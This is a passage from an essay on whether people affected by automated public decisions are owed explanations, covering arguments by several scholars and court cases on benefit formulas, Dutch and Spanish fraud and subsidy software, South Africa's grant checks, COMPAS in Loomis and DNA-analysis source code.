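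The danger depends on what the language model does. If it only turns Ms Vega's score sheet into plain English, an official can check the letter against the sheet. If it rates a prisoner's risk from his file, its statement of reasons is also generated text, and nothing guarantees that the statement describes what produced the rating. Suppose the stated reason is a missed appointment. The authority can delete the appointment from the file and run the model again, several times if its answers vary. If the rating stays the same, the appointment did not decide it, though it may have contributed.

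Officials also invent reasons after making a decision, as Zerilli and colleagues stress, but a court can hold an authority to the reasons its officials sign. An authority could adopt reasons written by a language model on the same terms. An official would then have to check that the reasons were true and supported the decision, so the authority would save less work than it had hoped.

### Criteria that must be discovered

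In a 2026 article in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, Cordasco and Véliz challenge the claim that an interest in self-advocacy supports a general right to explanation. They argue that an explanation serves this interest only if it is reliable, meaning it tracks the truth, and verifiable, meaning others can check it independently. They find that these demands conflict with accuracy in open-ended decisions, where the decision-maker must discover the right criteria rather than set them in advance. The conflict arises for human decision-makers, and a similar one arises for AI systems. Since a general requirement to give full explanations would make such decisions systematically worse, self-advocacy alone cannot support a general right. Authorities and firms may still owe explanations for the sake of legality, fairness or trust.

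This could happen in hiring, for example. Nobody can list everything that makes a good colleague, and an experienced manager notices signs that she can't fully put into words. If rejected applicants must be able to check the manager's reasons, she can consider only qualifications and test scores, and perhaps make worse choices. Or she can keep using her hunches and give incomplete reasons.

The argument from discovery mostly doesn't apply to benefit rules. Statutes and regulations set the income limit, the residence test and the allowance for each child, so an official who applies them has no criteria to discover and loses no accuracy by explaining the result. But welfare offices also make predictions, and no law specified which of Rotterdam's 315 factors were signs of fraud. Criminal courts also apply fixed rules, such as maximum sentences, and predict reoffending. A law that requires a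 judge to consider danger to the public doesn't specify what makes someone dangerous. In both fields, the argument therefore has little force against explaining how an authority applied a rule, and more against explaining a prediction.

Even for predictions, the conflict isn't inevitable. Developers discover the criteria while they train a model, and those criteria are usually fixed by the time it scores a defendant. Rudin's algorithm derived its rule for predicting arrest from Florida data, yet the rule fits in a sentence and anyone can check it. Explanation reduces accuracy only if a model too complex to check predicts better, and researchers can measure whether it does. The argument looks stronger for a parole board that forms an overall impression of a prisoner, since the board may be unable to write down what it has learned.

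The grounds that Cordasco and Véliz do not reject matter a great deal in public decisions. A state may take away someone's benefit or liberty only as the law allows, and that person can't tell whether the state followed the law without knowing what it relied on. Legality therefore supports telling people the rule and the facts in their own case. It gives less support to another part of Vredenburgh's proposal, telling people what conduct generally leads to the outcomes the rules reward. The philosophers Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg also reject a general right as often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, according to *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*, a summary of their article by the research group MINT.

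### Accuracy in practice

Buijsman replies to the outcome-based critics that real understanding of a system would improve the decisions made with it. In high-stakes settings a program rarely acts alone, so the outcome depends on how officials use its results. In experiments, people given an accurate system have often ignored it or stopped thinking for themselves, and explanations have mostly made little difference. Buijsman infers that these explanations failed to make people understand the systems, and he cites a few studies in which explanations that made the results easier to check did help. He may be right, but if so, most of the evidence neither supports nor refutes his claim.

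Buijsman has firmer grounds for saying that explanations help to correct mistakes afterwards. Someone who suspects a wrong date has to see the data that the authority used. If the data are right but the authority drew a bad conclusion from them, she has to know how it reasoned, which she cannot learn from a list of error rates. He is less sure that explanations help developers to repair an opaque system, since developers can often do little except retrain it on different data.

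He concedes that if an opaque system still produces better results after all this, the argument from outcomes gives no reason to reject it. But he thinks authorities can often avoid choosing between better results and explanations. They must be able to explain the final decision, and they can sometimes do that without explaining the tool. One hospital program suggests tests that would help establish whether a patient has sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Doctors diagnose from the test results and can explain the diagnosis without mentioning the program. A health insurer uses a program to score claims and automatically pays those with high scores. Employees decide the rest without AI assistance and end up paying many of them, so there is a person who can give reasons for every refusal.

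A benefit office could copy the insurer and automate approvals while leaving every refusal to an official who never sees the score. Ms Vega's city did the reverse by suspending her payments automatically. If an officer had first reviewed her file without the score, he would have had to give his own reasons, and she could have answered them with her receipt for June. The insurer's method is less suited to fraud checks, because being investigated is a burden and an opaque score would still determine who is investigated. Approvals may also need an explanation if the authority can later demand the money back.

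Buijsman's proposal would rule out much current practice in bail and parole. He advises against tools whose output is close to the decision itself, and a prediction that a defendant will reoffend is close to a recommendation to detain him. A court could instead release defendants with low scores and have a judge decide the other cases without seeing a score. But the judge would know that these defendants had not scored low, and might hold that against them.

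### Substitutes for an explanation

Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, which people could enforce in court. He uses "well-calibrated" more broadly than statisticians, who call a risk score calibrated if, for example, 30 percent of the people given a 30 percent chance of reoffending go on to reoffend. In his sense, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry standards of performance. He leaves open what due process, privacy and equality would add.

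Huq offers this mainly as an alternative to a right to have a human make or review the decision, though he also doubts that machines are generally more opaque than people. He argues that human review may do more harm than good because officials who override accurate predictions can add more errors than they remove. Studies found that probation officers' overrides made risk assessments less accurate. After the US Supreme Court let federal judges depart from a sentencing formula in 2005, the differences between judges' sentences grew sharply. Huq adds that welfare claimants may find an impersonal decision less humiliating than an interview with an official who dislikes them.

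Huq considers the case of an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. A conscientious person investigated and found the error. Huq warns against designing a whole system around such a case, since extra review could increase the total number of errors. That warning about human review is fair, but a well-calibrated system might not have helped her either, because a system can perform well across thousands of people and still hold a false record about one of them. She needed to see her record, and an authority can show people their records without letting officials override the system's predictions.

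Other proposals would give people evidence about how a system performs. Krishnan's approach to discrimination needs only the results for different groups. Buijsman proposes wider disclosure of a system's aims, its error rates and biases, and how well human oversight works. An authority could provide such evidence without opening the model, but Buijsman acknowledges that it would do little for someone challenging a single decision. That person would also need evidence about their own case, starting with the data in their file. They may need help to recognise what is wrong with it, as Kyle Behm did with his personality test.

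Babic and colleagues would replace the right to an explanation with a right to a justification. They argue that methods such as LIME are meant to show why a model produced its result but usually can't, whereas a justification only has to give good reasons for the result. For example, a patient low in the queue for a kidney might be told that others need one more urgently or are more likely to survive the operation.

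They compare this to an appeal, in which the higher court asks whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and ignores what may really have moved her. But the appeal court has a record of the facts that the trial established, and the defendant knows what is in it. A claimant who receives only a justification has nothing comparable. The authority could also choose its reasons after seeing the result, and Babic and colleagues accept that a decision can usually be justified in more than one way. (They still favour simple models for critical decisions where developers can build them.)

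They apply their right to social care as well as to medicine. Arkansas could have told Tammy Dobbs that it allocated hours according to need, which is a good reason if true. But if the software's mistake about cerebral palsy lowered her hours, that reason was not true in her case, and she would have needed the entries and the calculation behind her 32 hours to show this.

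## Court judgments on benefits and care budgets

The US Constitution forbids the state to take anyone's life, liberty or property without due process, meaning fair procedure. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that New York could not stop people's welfare payments without a hearing first, because someone wrongly cut off may have nothing to live on during an appeal. Officials had to give their reasons in advance, let recipients answer in person and question hostile witnesses, and afterwards state the evidence they relied on.

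Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the court limited the right to a hearing before benefits stop. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefit after officials concluded from medical reports that he was no longer disabled, and he wanted a hearing before the payments ended. The court ruled against him and said judges in such cases must weigh the person's interest, the risk of error under the existing procedure and how far another safeguard would reduce it, and the burden on the government. Eldridge's benefit did not depend on being poor, and his case rested mostly on written medical evidence, so a prior hearing seemed to add little.

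Eldridge did have an explanation, though, because the agency told recipients its reasons before it stopped a payment, summarised the evidence and let their representatives see the file. The court counted this in the agency's favour, so the court's refusal to require a hearing gives little support to an authority that does not disclose its reasons.

### The test in numbers

The court never expressed the test as a calculation, and judges rarely have the figures for one, but invented numbers show how the test can lead to either result. Suppose Ms Vega's city makes 10,000 decisions a year against claimants and gets 800 of them wrong.

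| Safeguard | Mistakes corrected | Loss from each mistake | Loss prevented | Cost to the city |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A letter listing the entries behind each suspension, where many mistakes are wrong dates | 200 | $2,000 | $400,000 | $150,000 |
| An expert's report on each suspension by an opaque model | 16 | $2,000 | $32,000 | $600,000 |
| The same report, where the decision sets a disabled person's care budget | 16 | $50,000 | $800,000 | $600,000 |

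On these figures, a court would require the letter. It would require the expert's report for care budgets but not for ordinary suspensions, even though the report is equally informative in both cases.

The second row may understate the report's value. If one of those sixteen people discovers that the fault lies in the model, the city can correct all 800 mistakes and prevent losses of $1.6 million. A test designed around one claimant's hearing easily misses this wider benefit. The test also requires an estimate of how often the system goes wrong, which outsiders can hardly make while the authority keeps the system secret.

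### Idaho's care budgets

*K.W. v. Armstrong* shows what people can learn when a state has to explain its decisions. Idaho uses Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to give adults with developmental disabilities an annual budget for the support they need to live outside an institution. An assessor recorded each person's abilities and needs, and a spreadsheet formula converted the answers into a dollar amount. The state had derived the formula's weights statistically from its spending on earlier participants.

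In 2011 many budgets fell, and the letters telling people their new amount did not adequately explain what had lowered it. When the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho asked for the formula, the state called it a trade secret, and the organization had to sue to get it.

The case was first about the letters. A federal judge stopped the state from cutting budgets until it gave people proper reasons, and in 2015 an appeals court upheld that protection for the whole class of participants. The state could have improved the letters fairly cheaply, but by then the participants' lawyers had the formula, and their experts found it badly made. The state had discarded most of its records as incomplete or implausible before calculating the weights, and had not kept checking whether the resulting budgets met people's needs.

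In March 2016 the judge ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived participants of their money. He ordered the state to test it regularly, explain its results better and make sure that people who could not manage an appeal alone had someone suitable to help.

A case-specific letter would not have exposed the bad data. A woman might have read, correctly, that her budget fell by $3,000 because the assessor now thought she could dress herself. She could have disputed that assessment, but she could not have known that the $3,000 figure was calculated from what remained of a faulty dataset, and her lawyer would have needed the formula and a statistician to find out. The Idaho case is therefore good evidence for Vredenburgh's proposal of expert help, and for disclosing rules as well as individual results.

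Idaho settled in 2017. It agreed to involve participants in developing a replacement, which took years, and to protect their budgets in the meantime.

### Arkansas's home-care hours

Unlike Idaho, which allotted money, Arkansas allotted hours of care. An assessor asked each disabled or elderly person a long list of questions, and software used some of the answers to place the person in one of 23 groups, each with its own number of hours. Tammy Dobbs got 32 hours a week, and a nurse who thought she needed more could no longer add any.

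Two courts objected, for different reasons. In *Jacobs v. Gillespie*, a federal judge found in 2016 that the state's letters did not adequately explain the cuts. The letters told recipients that their hours had fallen and that they could appeal, but gave no explanation specific to each case. American judges tend to use "inadequate notice" for both a failure to announce a cut and a failure to explain it, so readers may wrongly assume that a clearer announcement would have been enough.

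The state courts dealt with inadequate public notice. Arkansas agencies must announce proposed rules and invite comments, but the Department of Human Services announced this rule without saying that a new formula would set people's care hours. In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against using the formula on the recipients who had sued. They had described missing meals and sitting in soiled clothes. A trial judge struck down the rule in May 2018, then blocked the department's attempt to bring the formula back through an emergency rule.

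This requirement is close to the duty Lazar says officials owe the public. If the department had announced the formula properly and then ignored the comments, it would have met the requirement, but the mistake about cerebral palsy would still have been in the software.

In 2019 Arkansas moved to a method based on how long particular tasks take, such as bathing or preparing a meal. Claimants can dispute these times much more easily than their membership of a group. The state also introduced a new assessment of who qualified for the programme, and Legal Aid of Arkansas was soon contesting decisions to remove people from it.

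### The Dutch fraud-risk system

The Dutch system SyRI (System Risk Indication) let public bodies combine their records to look for people likely to commit benefit fraud, tax fraud or breaches of labour law. The legislation allowed 17 categories of data, including work, fines, taxes, property, housing, education, pensions, debts, benefits and health insurance. A government agency replaced names with codes, linked the files and ran a risk model over them. It then restored the identities of the people the model had flagged, and ministry analysts decided which of them to report to the participating bodies. A report could stay on a register for two years. The claimants who challenged SyRI in court did not have to prove that a computer had cut their benefits.

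The people involved were mostly unaware of this. The government announced each project in its official gazette, but it had no duty to tell individual residents that it had processed their data or made a risk report about them. So SyRI failed to give people notice, before any question of explanation arose. People could ask whether the register held a report on them, but hardly anyone asks about a report they have no reason to think exists.

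The state also kept the model and its risk indicators secret, arguing that people who knew the indicators could change their behaviour to avoid detection. That is a stronger reason for withholding particular thresholds from the public than for withholding the model's workings from the court, which had to decide the case without them. The campaigners who sued said that SyRI might use self-learning methods to profile people. The state denied this, and the judges could not establish who was right.

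On 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled for the campaigners under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. The court accepted that the state may use new technology to fight fraud. But it held that more intrusive measures need stronger safeguards, and it could not tell whether SyRI's were good enough. SyRI had mainly searched poorer districts, so it might have linked fraud to low income or a migrant background, and nobody outside could check whether the model corrected for that. The court found that the legislation was not transparent or verifiable enough to justify the intrusion. It left open whether the risk reports counted as automated decisions under EU data-protection law.

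Under *Mathews*, a court asks how much a safeguard would reduce mistakes. The judges in The Hague could not tell how many mistakes SyRI made, and they held that against the state. This approach lets a court apply a cost-benefit test to a secret system, because the party with the information loses if it won't produce it. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended, but neither the ruling nor the shutdown gave an explanation to the people SyRI had flagged.

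### Spain's electricity discount

BOSCO, the program in the Spanish case, applies fixed rules on who may have the *bono social*, a discount on household electricity bills, and makes no predictions. Suppliers use it to check against official databases whether an applicant qualifies. After a court ruling in 2016, the government tightened the rules and required everyone who already had the discount to reapply by the end of 2018. The Free Software Foundation Europe, which campaigns for open code, reports in *The social value of the freedom to study source code* that close to 1.5 million beneficiaries were approved, compared with 2.4 million under the old scheme and an estimated 4.5 million who met the criteria.

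Stricter rules and people who never reapplied could account for much of that gap. But rejected applicants also began contacting Civio, a Madrid non-profit that investigates public bodies. One was a retired widow who had applied under the income test. FSFE explains that she qualified as a widowed pensioner even if her income was over the limit, but BOSCO rejected her automatically. Civio also told the courts that the program asked large families for a consent that the law did not require.

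Civio asked the energy-transition ministry in September 2018 for BOSCO's technical specification, its test results and its source code. The ministry did not reply. According to the Supreme Court's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), the ministry later argued that a program was not public information, that disclosure would endanger security and personal data, that others could copy the state's intellectual property, and that it could not release even part of the material.

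In February 2019 Spain's transparency council rejected the security argument because the ministry had given almost no reasons for it. The council ordered the ministry to release the specification and test results but held that copyright protected the code. The ministry handed over a description of what the program did and a set of test cases. That year, according to its *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, Civio revealed errors that kept eligible people from getting the discount. It went to court for the code to check for more errors.

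It lost twice. The trial judge held in 2021 that the lawfulness of a refusal depends on the legislation, not the software, and that any applicant who disagreed could appeal. The judge also thought the two documents showed how BOSCO worked and that the allegation of errors was unfounded. Both arguments are weak. The widow could appeal, but she had little to argue if she did not know which rule BOSCO had applied to her. A specification describes what programmers meant the software to do, and in Arkansas the software did something else.

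The government also expanded its security defence in court. An official responsible for the system testified that attackers who read the code might find a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw unknown to its makers. The official said they could use it to reach linked databases that show who is disabled or has suffered gender violence, alter the records, or mine cryptocurrency on the ministry's computers. The National Cryptologic Centre, a government security body, added that publishing any program's code makes its weaknesses more serious. The National Court accepted these security arguments in April 2024, along with the copyright argument.

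The Supreme Court reversed that judgment on 11 September 2025. According to Civio (2025), the court accepted that disclosure can carry risks but required judges to weigh the specific risk in each case. The lower courts had relied on the experts' general warnings, which would have allowed the state to refuse to disclose any program. The judges noted that officials can foresee most security risks and design for them. They also thought that outside scrutiny can help find and fix weaknesses, citing Radar Covid, the contact-tracing app used in the pandemic, but admitted that this benefit was as hypothetical as the harm. They rejected the concern about personal data because the code contains the rules, not the applicants' records.

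The court gave the copyright argument little weight because the state owned BOSCO, did not sell it, and never showed what it would lose from disclosure. A private vendor could more easily show a loss, so the ruling is less useful against claims of commercial secrecy.

The court favored disclosure because BOSCO decides by itself, gives no reasons and can repeat one mistake across thousands of applications. The court called this repetition a multiplier effect. It also observed that Spain had no independent authority to check such programs.

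The widow needed to be told, in one sentence, that BOSCO had checked her income and not her pension, so source code is still an odd remedy for her. A separate duty to give applicants reasons would also be needed.

Despite the ruling, the government had still not handed over the code at the end of 2025, and Civio made enforcing the judgment one of its aims for 2026. The known errors were therefore found without the code, but answering Civio's question from 2018, whether there are others, still requires it. Such delays are common in Spain. Civio counted 324 breaches of transparency rulings by central government and 942 by regional and local bodies between 2015 and March 2025.

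Other authorities have been slow to follow the BOSCO ruling. Galicia's government and its transparency commission refused to share the model of an AI system that matches unemployed people with job offers. They argued that publication would deprive the region of its return on investment and cited unspecified security problems, according to Civio's *La Comisión de transparencia gallega y la Xunta se niegan a compartir* (2026). Civio has taken them to court. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) reports that Civio also has a €25,000 grant to record which arguments agencies use to resist the ruling and to choose two or three cases for enforcing it.

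### South Africa's distress grant

In South Africa, the dispute was mostly about a rule that people understood but thought absurd. The Social Relief of Distress grant began in May 2020 for people with almost no income, and now pays R370 a month, about $23. Regulations from April 2022 required people to apply online and in many cases treated the result of an automated check as final. The system searched government databases and applicants' bank accounts for income. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) that any deposit could count as income, even a loan or money the applicant was holding for somebody else.

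Gaffley reports that the number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, and attributes the fall to the new digital process. Some of the fall must have another cause, because the 2022 regulations also lowered the income limit, which has since risen to R624 a month. Gaffley works for the Global Center on AI Governance, which the appeal court later admitted as a friend of the court, an outside body that offers argument.

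Two campaign groups, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, challenged the regulations in 2023. On 23 January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court in Pretoria found several of them unconstitutional, including those that authorised the bank and database checks. The judge thought the system's design had an "ulterior purpose" of excluding people, according to *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* (Roberts, 2026). He ordered the government to accept applications in person, to increase the grant progressively and to raise the income limit with the cost of living.

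The state appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reported that the campaigners told the judges that the databases wrongly excluded people at a rate of 33 percent and that 99 percent of appeals failed. If these figures, which come from one side, are even roughly right, explaining each refusal would do little unless appeals were also handled differently. An applicant who knows that the system wrongly counted a loan as income can still lose the appeal.

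The government's main argument was that expanding the grant as the High Court ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, while the judges asked whether people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online (Damons, 2026, *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*). That estimate is for a larger grant that reaches more people, so it doesn't show how much it would cost to tell applicants which deposit had counted against them, or to let them show that it was a loan.

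The appeal court had still not given judgment on 25 November 2026. Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that about 8 million people were receiving the grant, which the government has extended to March 2028, and that a permanent replacement was on hold until the ruling.

### What claimants gained

These judgments are good evidence of what the law requires of a state that cuts a benefit or combines people's records, but much weaker evidence that explanations help claimants. Idaho's participants kept their money because a judge froze the cuts, and people in Arkansas got care hours back because judges stopped the state from using its formula. Neither result depended on people understanding a better letter. Lawyers also choose cases they can win, so the judgments don't show how common such errors are.

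Courts seldom check who gets paid after their rulings. In Spain, more than half of the households entitled to the electricity discount were still not getting it a year after the BOSCO ruling, according to CostedeOportunidad's *El bono social eléctrico*. Many of those households may never have applied, and the code was slow to appear, so the figure doesn't show that the ruling failed. To measure how much explanations help, researchers would have to give reasons to some refused applicants and not to others, then compare how many in each group recovered money they were owed.

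## Court judgments on sentencing and criminal evidence

In *State v. Loomis*, still the leading American case on risk scores at sentencing, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed the use of a score whose calculation was secret. It did so even though prosecutors normally have to show defendants the evidence against them, which ought to make a secret calculation harder to use in a criminal court than in a welfare office.

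### What Loomis and his judge saw

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He said he had driven it only afterwards, and he pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The plea agreement still let the judge consider the shooting. Before sentencing, the judge ordered a background report on Loomis, which had his COMPAS results attached.

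In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, Justice Bradley (2016) explains that Northpointe designed COMPAS to help corrections staff place, supervise and treat offenders. It uses a person's criminal file and an interview. One part of the assessment identifies needs such as housing or treatment for addiction. The other part, which Loomis challenged, uses three bars to rate the risk of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and reoffending violently, each on a scale of one to ten. The scores are based on how people with similar histories have behaved. Wisconsin's corrections department warns, for example, that someone young and unemployed, with an early first arrest and past failures under supervision, will get a medium or high score for violence even if he has never been violent.

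Loomis scored high on all three COMPAS risk scores. He and the judge saw the same bar chart and the same list of 21 questions and answers, which recorded 12 arrests and four new charges or arrests while on probation. Neither saw the weights, which Northpointe keeps as a trade secret. David Thompson, an expert witness for Loomis, said the judge did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

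The background report warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The prosecutor still asked the judge to use them in choosing the sentence. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community, and refused probation because of the seriousness of the crime, his history under supervision and the results of the risk tools. The two sentences came to six years in prison and five years under supervision.

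Loomis argued that using the score violated due process because he could not check its accuracy, it judged him as a member of a group, and it took his sex into account. The court rejected all three arguments. It said a score based on group data could still help a judge who also weighed the facts about the individual. It also reasoned that men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that ignored sex would misjudge both.

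Nobody in court could establish how COMPAS used sex. Loomis thought it counted being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared men with men and women with women. If the state was right, a woman with a score of 8 would probably be less likely to reoffend than a man with the same score, and a judge comparing the two would need to know that. The court approved the use of sex without finding out which account was true.

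### Is checking the answers enough?

The court said that Loomis could challenge the score's accuracy by checking the 21 answers and pointing to other facts that suggested the score was wrong. Checking the answers could catch some mistakes, such as the form recording 12 arrests instead of 2.

However, he could not have shown from his own report how much the mistake mattered. Glenn Rodríguez had the same problem in New York. Checking his answers also does not allow a defendant to find a programming error like the one in Arkansas, or to argue that the formula gives too much weight to old arrests. The list may also have been incomplete. According to Northpointe's guide, COMPAS relies mostly on criminal history but makes some use of other factors, such as criminal associates and drug or alcohol abuse.

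It is also hard to rebut a score with other facts without knowing which facts it already includes. The judge had the same difficulty, and may have counted Loomis's history under supervision twice. He gave that history and the risk tools as separate reasons for refusing probation, but the questionnaire had already covered how often Loomis broke the law on probation or went back to prison from parole.

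Loomis relied on *Gardner v. Florida*, a 1977 case in which a Florida judge had sentenced Gardner to death although the jury recommended life imprisonment. The judge based the sentence partly on a background report that neither side's lawyers had seen in full. Justice Stevens (1977) concluded that the state had denied Gardner due process by using information he had no chance to deny or explain. Only two other justices joined that opinion. According to the US Supreme Court's official summary, Justice White reached the same result under the ban on cruel and unusual punishments, reasoning that choosing who should die requires particular reliability. A Wisconsin appeal court later applied Stevens's reasoning to lesser sentences, saying that nobody is better placed than the defendant to correct a report about him.

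The court in *Loomis* distinguished Gardner's case because Loomis had seen everything the judge saw. This answers the objection that the judge had private information, but Loomis still could not explain the score. The law professor Danielle Citron made this point on the day of the ruling, writing in *(Un)Fairness of Risk Scores in Criminal Sentencing* that Loomis and his lawyers had notice of the score but that how the company produced it was a mystery.

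Even so, the older rule gives Loomis only part of what he needed. A defendant knows his own life better than anyone, so he is the right person to check the answers, but he needs an expert with access to the formula to judge the statistical weights.

### The written warnings

The court allowed judges to use the scores, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Judges also may not treat the scores as decisive on whether a person can live safely in the community. They must give other reasons that independently support the sentence, but the court did not require an explanation of the score.

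Every background report that includes COMPAS scores must also warn the judge that:

- Northpointe has kept the weights secret;
- the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular individuals;
- some studies suggest that COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
- nobody had yet tested it on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need regular updating;
- Northpointe developed it for corrections staff, not for sentencing.

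These warnings might make a judge more sceptical, but they are the same in every defendant's report and don't show how far to discount a particular score. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) discuss a more specific warning, a yellow flag on any prediction the model makes with low confidence, such as a 50 percent chance of reoffending. They consider this legally safer in the United Kingdom than hiding uncertain predictions from the official, but say it is unclear whether it would improve decisions.

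Judges can also easily satisfy the requirement of independent reasons. Loomis's judge said afterwards that he would have passed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court concluded that he had given the score little or no weight. Loomis's own lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged the sentence if the judge had never mentioned the score. But any judge can say afterwards that the sentence would have been the same without the score, and a defendant can hardly disprove it.

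Two justices agreed with the result but had reservations. Chief Justice Roggensack stressed that judges may consider a score but may not rely on it. Justice Abrahamson wrote that the court's lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem. The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked and received few answers, yet the court had refused to let Northpointe file a brief. She wanted sentencing judges to discuss the strengths and weaknesses of any risk tool on the record.

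Northpointe's successor presented the outcome as an endorsement in equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, while Freeman (2016), in *Algorithmic Injustice*, argued that the court had failed to protect defendants. Lu (2025) describes the case law on risk scores as still relatively limited, with *Loomis* as its foundation, although the ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts. That is a weak foundation, because the court permitted a score that nobody could explain to the defendant and that nobody had tested on the state's own offenders. (Studies of COMPAS elsewhere had reached conflicting conclusions about its accuracy.)

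### Source code in DNA cases

Defendants have had more success with software that produces evidence for a trial. TrueAllele, a program sold by Cybergenetics, analyses DNA samples that are too small or too mixed for traditional methods. It calculates how much more probable the data are if the defendant contributed to the sample than if an unrelated person did.

How such a program treats faint signals can greatly affect the strength of the evidence. John Wakefield stood trial in New York for strangling a man with a guitar amplifier cord in 2010. The state police laboratory disregarded the faintest signals in DNA from the back of the victim's collar and reported a 1 in 1,088 chance that an unrelated person's DNA would fit the mixture. TrueAllele used all the signals and calculated that Wakefield was 170 quintillion times more likely to have contributed than an unrelated black person. The two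 statistics are not directly comparable, but a jury would find the second far more convincing.

In *People v Wakefield*, New York's highest court upheld the denial of Wakefield's request for TrueAllele's source code, in an opinion by Chief Judge DiFiore (2022). The New Jersey Appellate Division had reached the opposite result a year earlier in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). Prosecutors in that case had used TrueAllele to link Pickett to a revolver and a ski mask after a fatal shooting in Jersey City. In both cases, the trial judge had to apply the *Frye* test, which requires that scientists in the relevant field generally accept a new method.

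| | *Pickett*, New Jersey | *Wakefield*, New York |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the prosecution had to show | That scientists accept the method and that the program carries it out correctly | That scientists accept the method |
| Studies testing the program | Inadequate: its developer wrote six of the seven peer-reviewed papers, and none examined the code | Adequate: about 25 studies, some by crime laboratories, supported its reliability |
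| How the defence asked for the code | A 24-page expert declaration and a proposed protective order | A discovery demand, with no later motion showing a particular need |
| Rules on disclosure | Broad, with an earlier ruling that opened a breathalyser's code | An older statute limited to listed items; the prosecutors did not have the code |

The courts disagreed most about the purpose of the *Frye* hearing. DiFiore separated the question of whether the code "performed accurately and as intended" from the question of whether scientists accepted the method. The New Jersey judges thought they had to answer both questions to assess reliability. Their approach suits software better, because a program can apply a sound method incorrectly.

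Tests on known samples can reveal such errors but may miss rare ones. If a fault affected one sample in 500, for example, a study of 100 random samples would have an 82 percent chance of missing it (0.998 to the power of 100). Two software experts, Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews, told the New Jersey court that the TrueAllele studies had used relatively few samples, and that correct results on those did not rule out errors on others.

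New York City's own DNA program, FST, offers the best evidence for inspecting code. FST had passed validation studies, and prosecutors had used it in thousands of cases, before reviewers obtained the code and found that it dropped some genetic data from the calculation without notifying the user. The city stopped using it. STRmix, a rival of TrueAllele, is a weaker example. The New Jersey Appellate Division cited coding errors in STRmix that affected 60 cases, but acknowledged that testing had revealed them before code review did. STRmix (2021) also objected that outside groups had given the court some incorrect information about its software.

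Wakefield also argued that he had been denied his constitutional right to confront witnesses. He said that the code was the real witness against him, since the program had produced the results. The majority replied that nobody can cross-examine code, and that his lawyers had been able to question Mark Perlin, who founded Cybergenetics and developed the program. Judge Rivera, writing for three of the seven judges, thought the lawyers could not question Perlin effectively about the program's assumptions without seeing the code. She also thought the trial judge should have excluded the results, because nobody independent had reviewed the code. But she voted to uphold the conviction because the other evidence was overwhelming, including testimony from three people that Wakefield had admitted the killing.

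The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest. Pickett had shown a particular need for the code, and the New York majority faulted Wakefield for not doing so. Rivera noted that a future defendant might still get the code under a protective order. But admitting a program's results in one case can discourage scrutiny in later ones. Prosecutors have since cited *Wakefield* to argue that TrueAllele needs no further hearing in New York. The New Jersey judges complained of a similar effect elsewhere. Eighteen courts had refused access to the code, and many relied on a 2012 Pennsylvania ruling that rested on two studies Perlin had helped to write.

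### Trade secrets and protective orders

Perlin set out the vendor's case for secrecy in *Pickett*. He said that at least ten other groups had developed similar software and that competitors would gain from seeing how his worked. He also thought the code would be of little use to the defence, because its roughly 170,000 lines would take about eight and a half years to read at ten lines an hour. He said anyone who doubted the program could test it online on samples whose contents they knew.

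A company that invests in a program may reasonably fear losing its advantage if rivals can read the code, but a court can let a defendant's expert examine the code and restrict what the expert does with it. In *Pickett* both sides accepted this in principle but disagreed about the terms. Cybergenetics would have let an expert view the code under video surveillance and take notes by hand, but not run the program, and any breach would have brought an automatic penalty of $1 million. The defence proposed that the expert work on an isolated computer supplied by the company, use software to examine the code and copy short extracts. Its proposed order would have excluded anyone with an interest in a competing product, kept the material under seal and exposed violators to civil and criminal penalties.

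If the code takes as long to read as Perlin said, an expert needs software to search and test it, and his terms would have prohibited such software. New Jersey's attorney general also conceded that disclosure would not harm the prosecution. The court concluded that trade-secret law exists to stop competitors from stealing information, not to conceal relevant evidence from a defendant.

A defendant who wins an order like this still needs an expert, and many defendants cannot afford one. The public also learns nothing unless the expert finds a fault that comes out in court. Reviewing COMPAS should be much quicker if, as Rudin suggests, people could follow the model once they saw it. Loomis had a harder legal problem because Wisconsin's rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing. Prosecutors therefore never had to prove that COMPAS was reliable enough to use, although they did have to prove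 this for TrueAllele.

New Jersey's appeal court also ordered disclosure in *State v. Arteaga* (2023), holding that a man charged with robbery was entitled to information about the facial recognition software that had led police to him. This included the software's error rates, which a defendant can use without reading any code.

### Canada's question about validity

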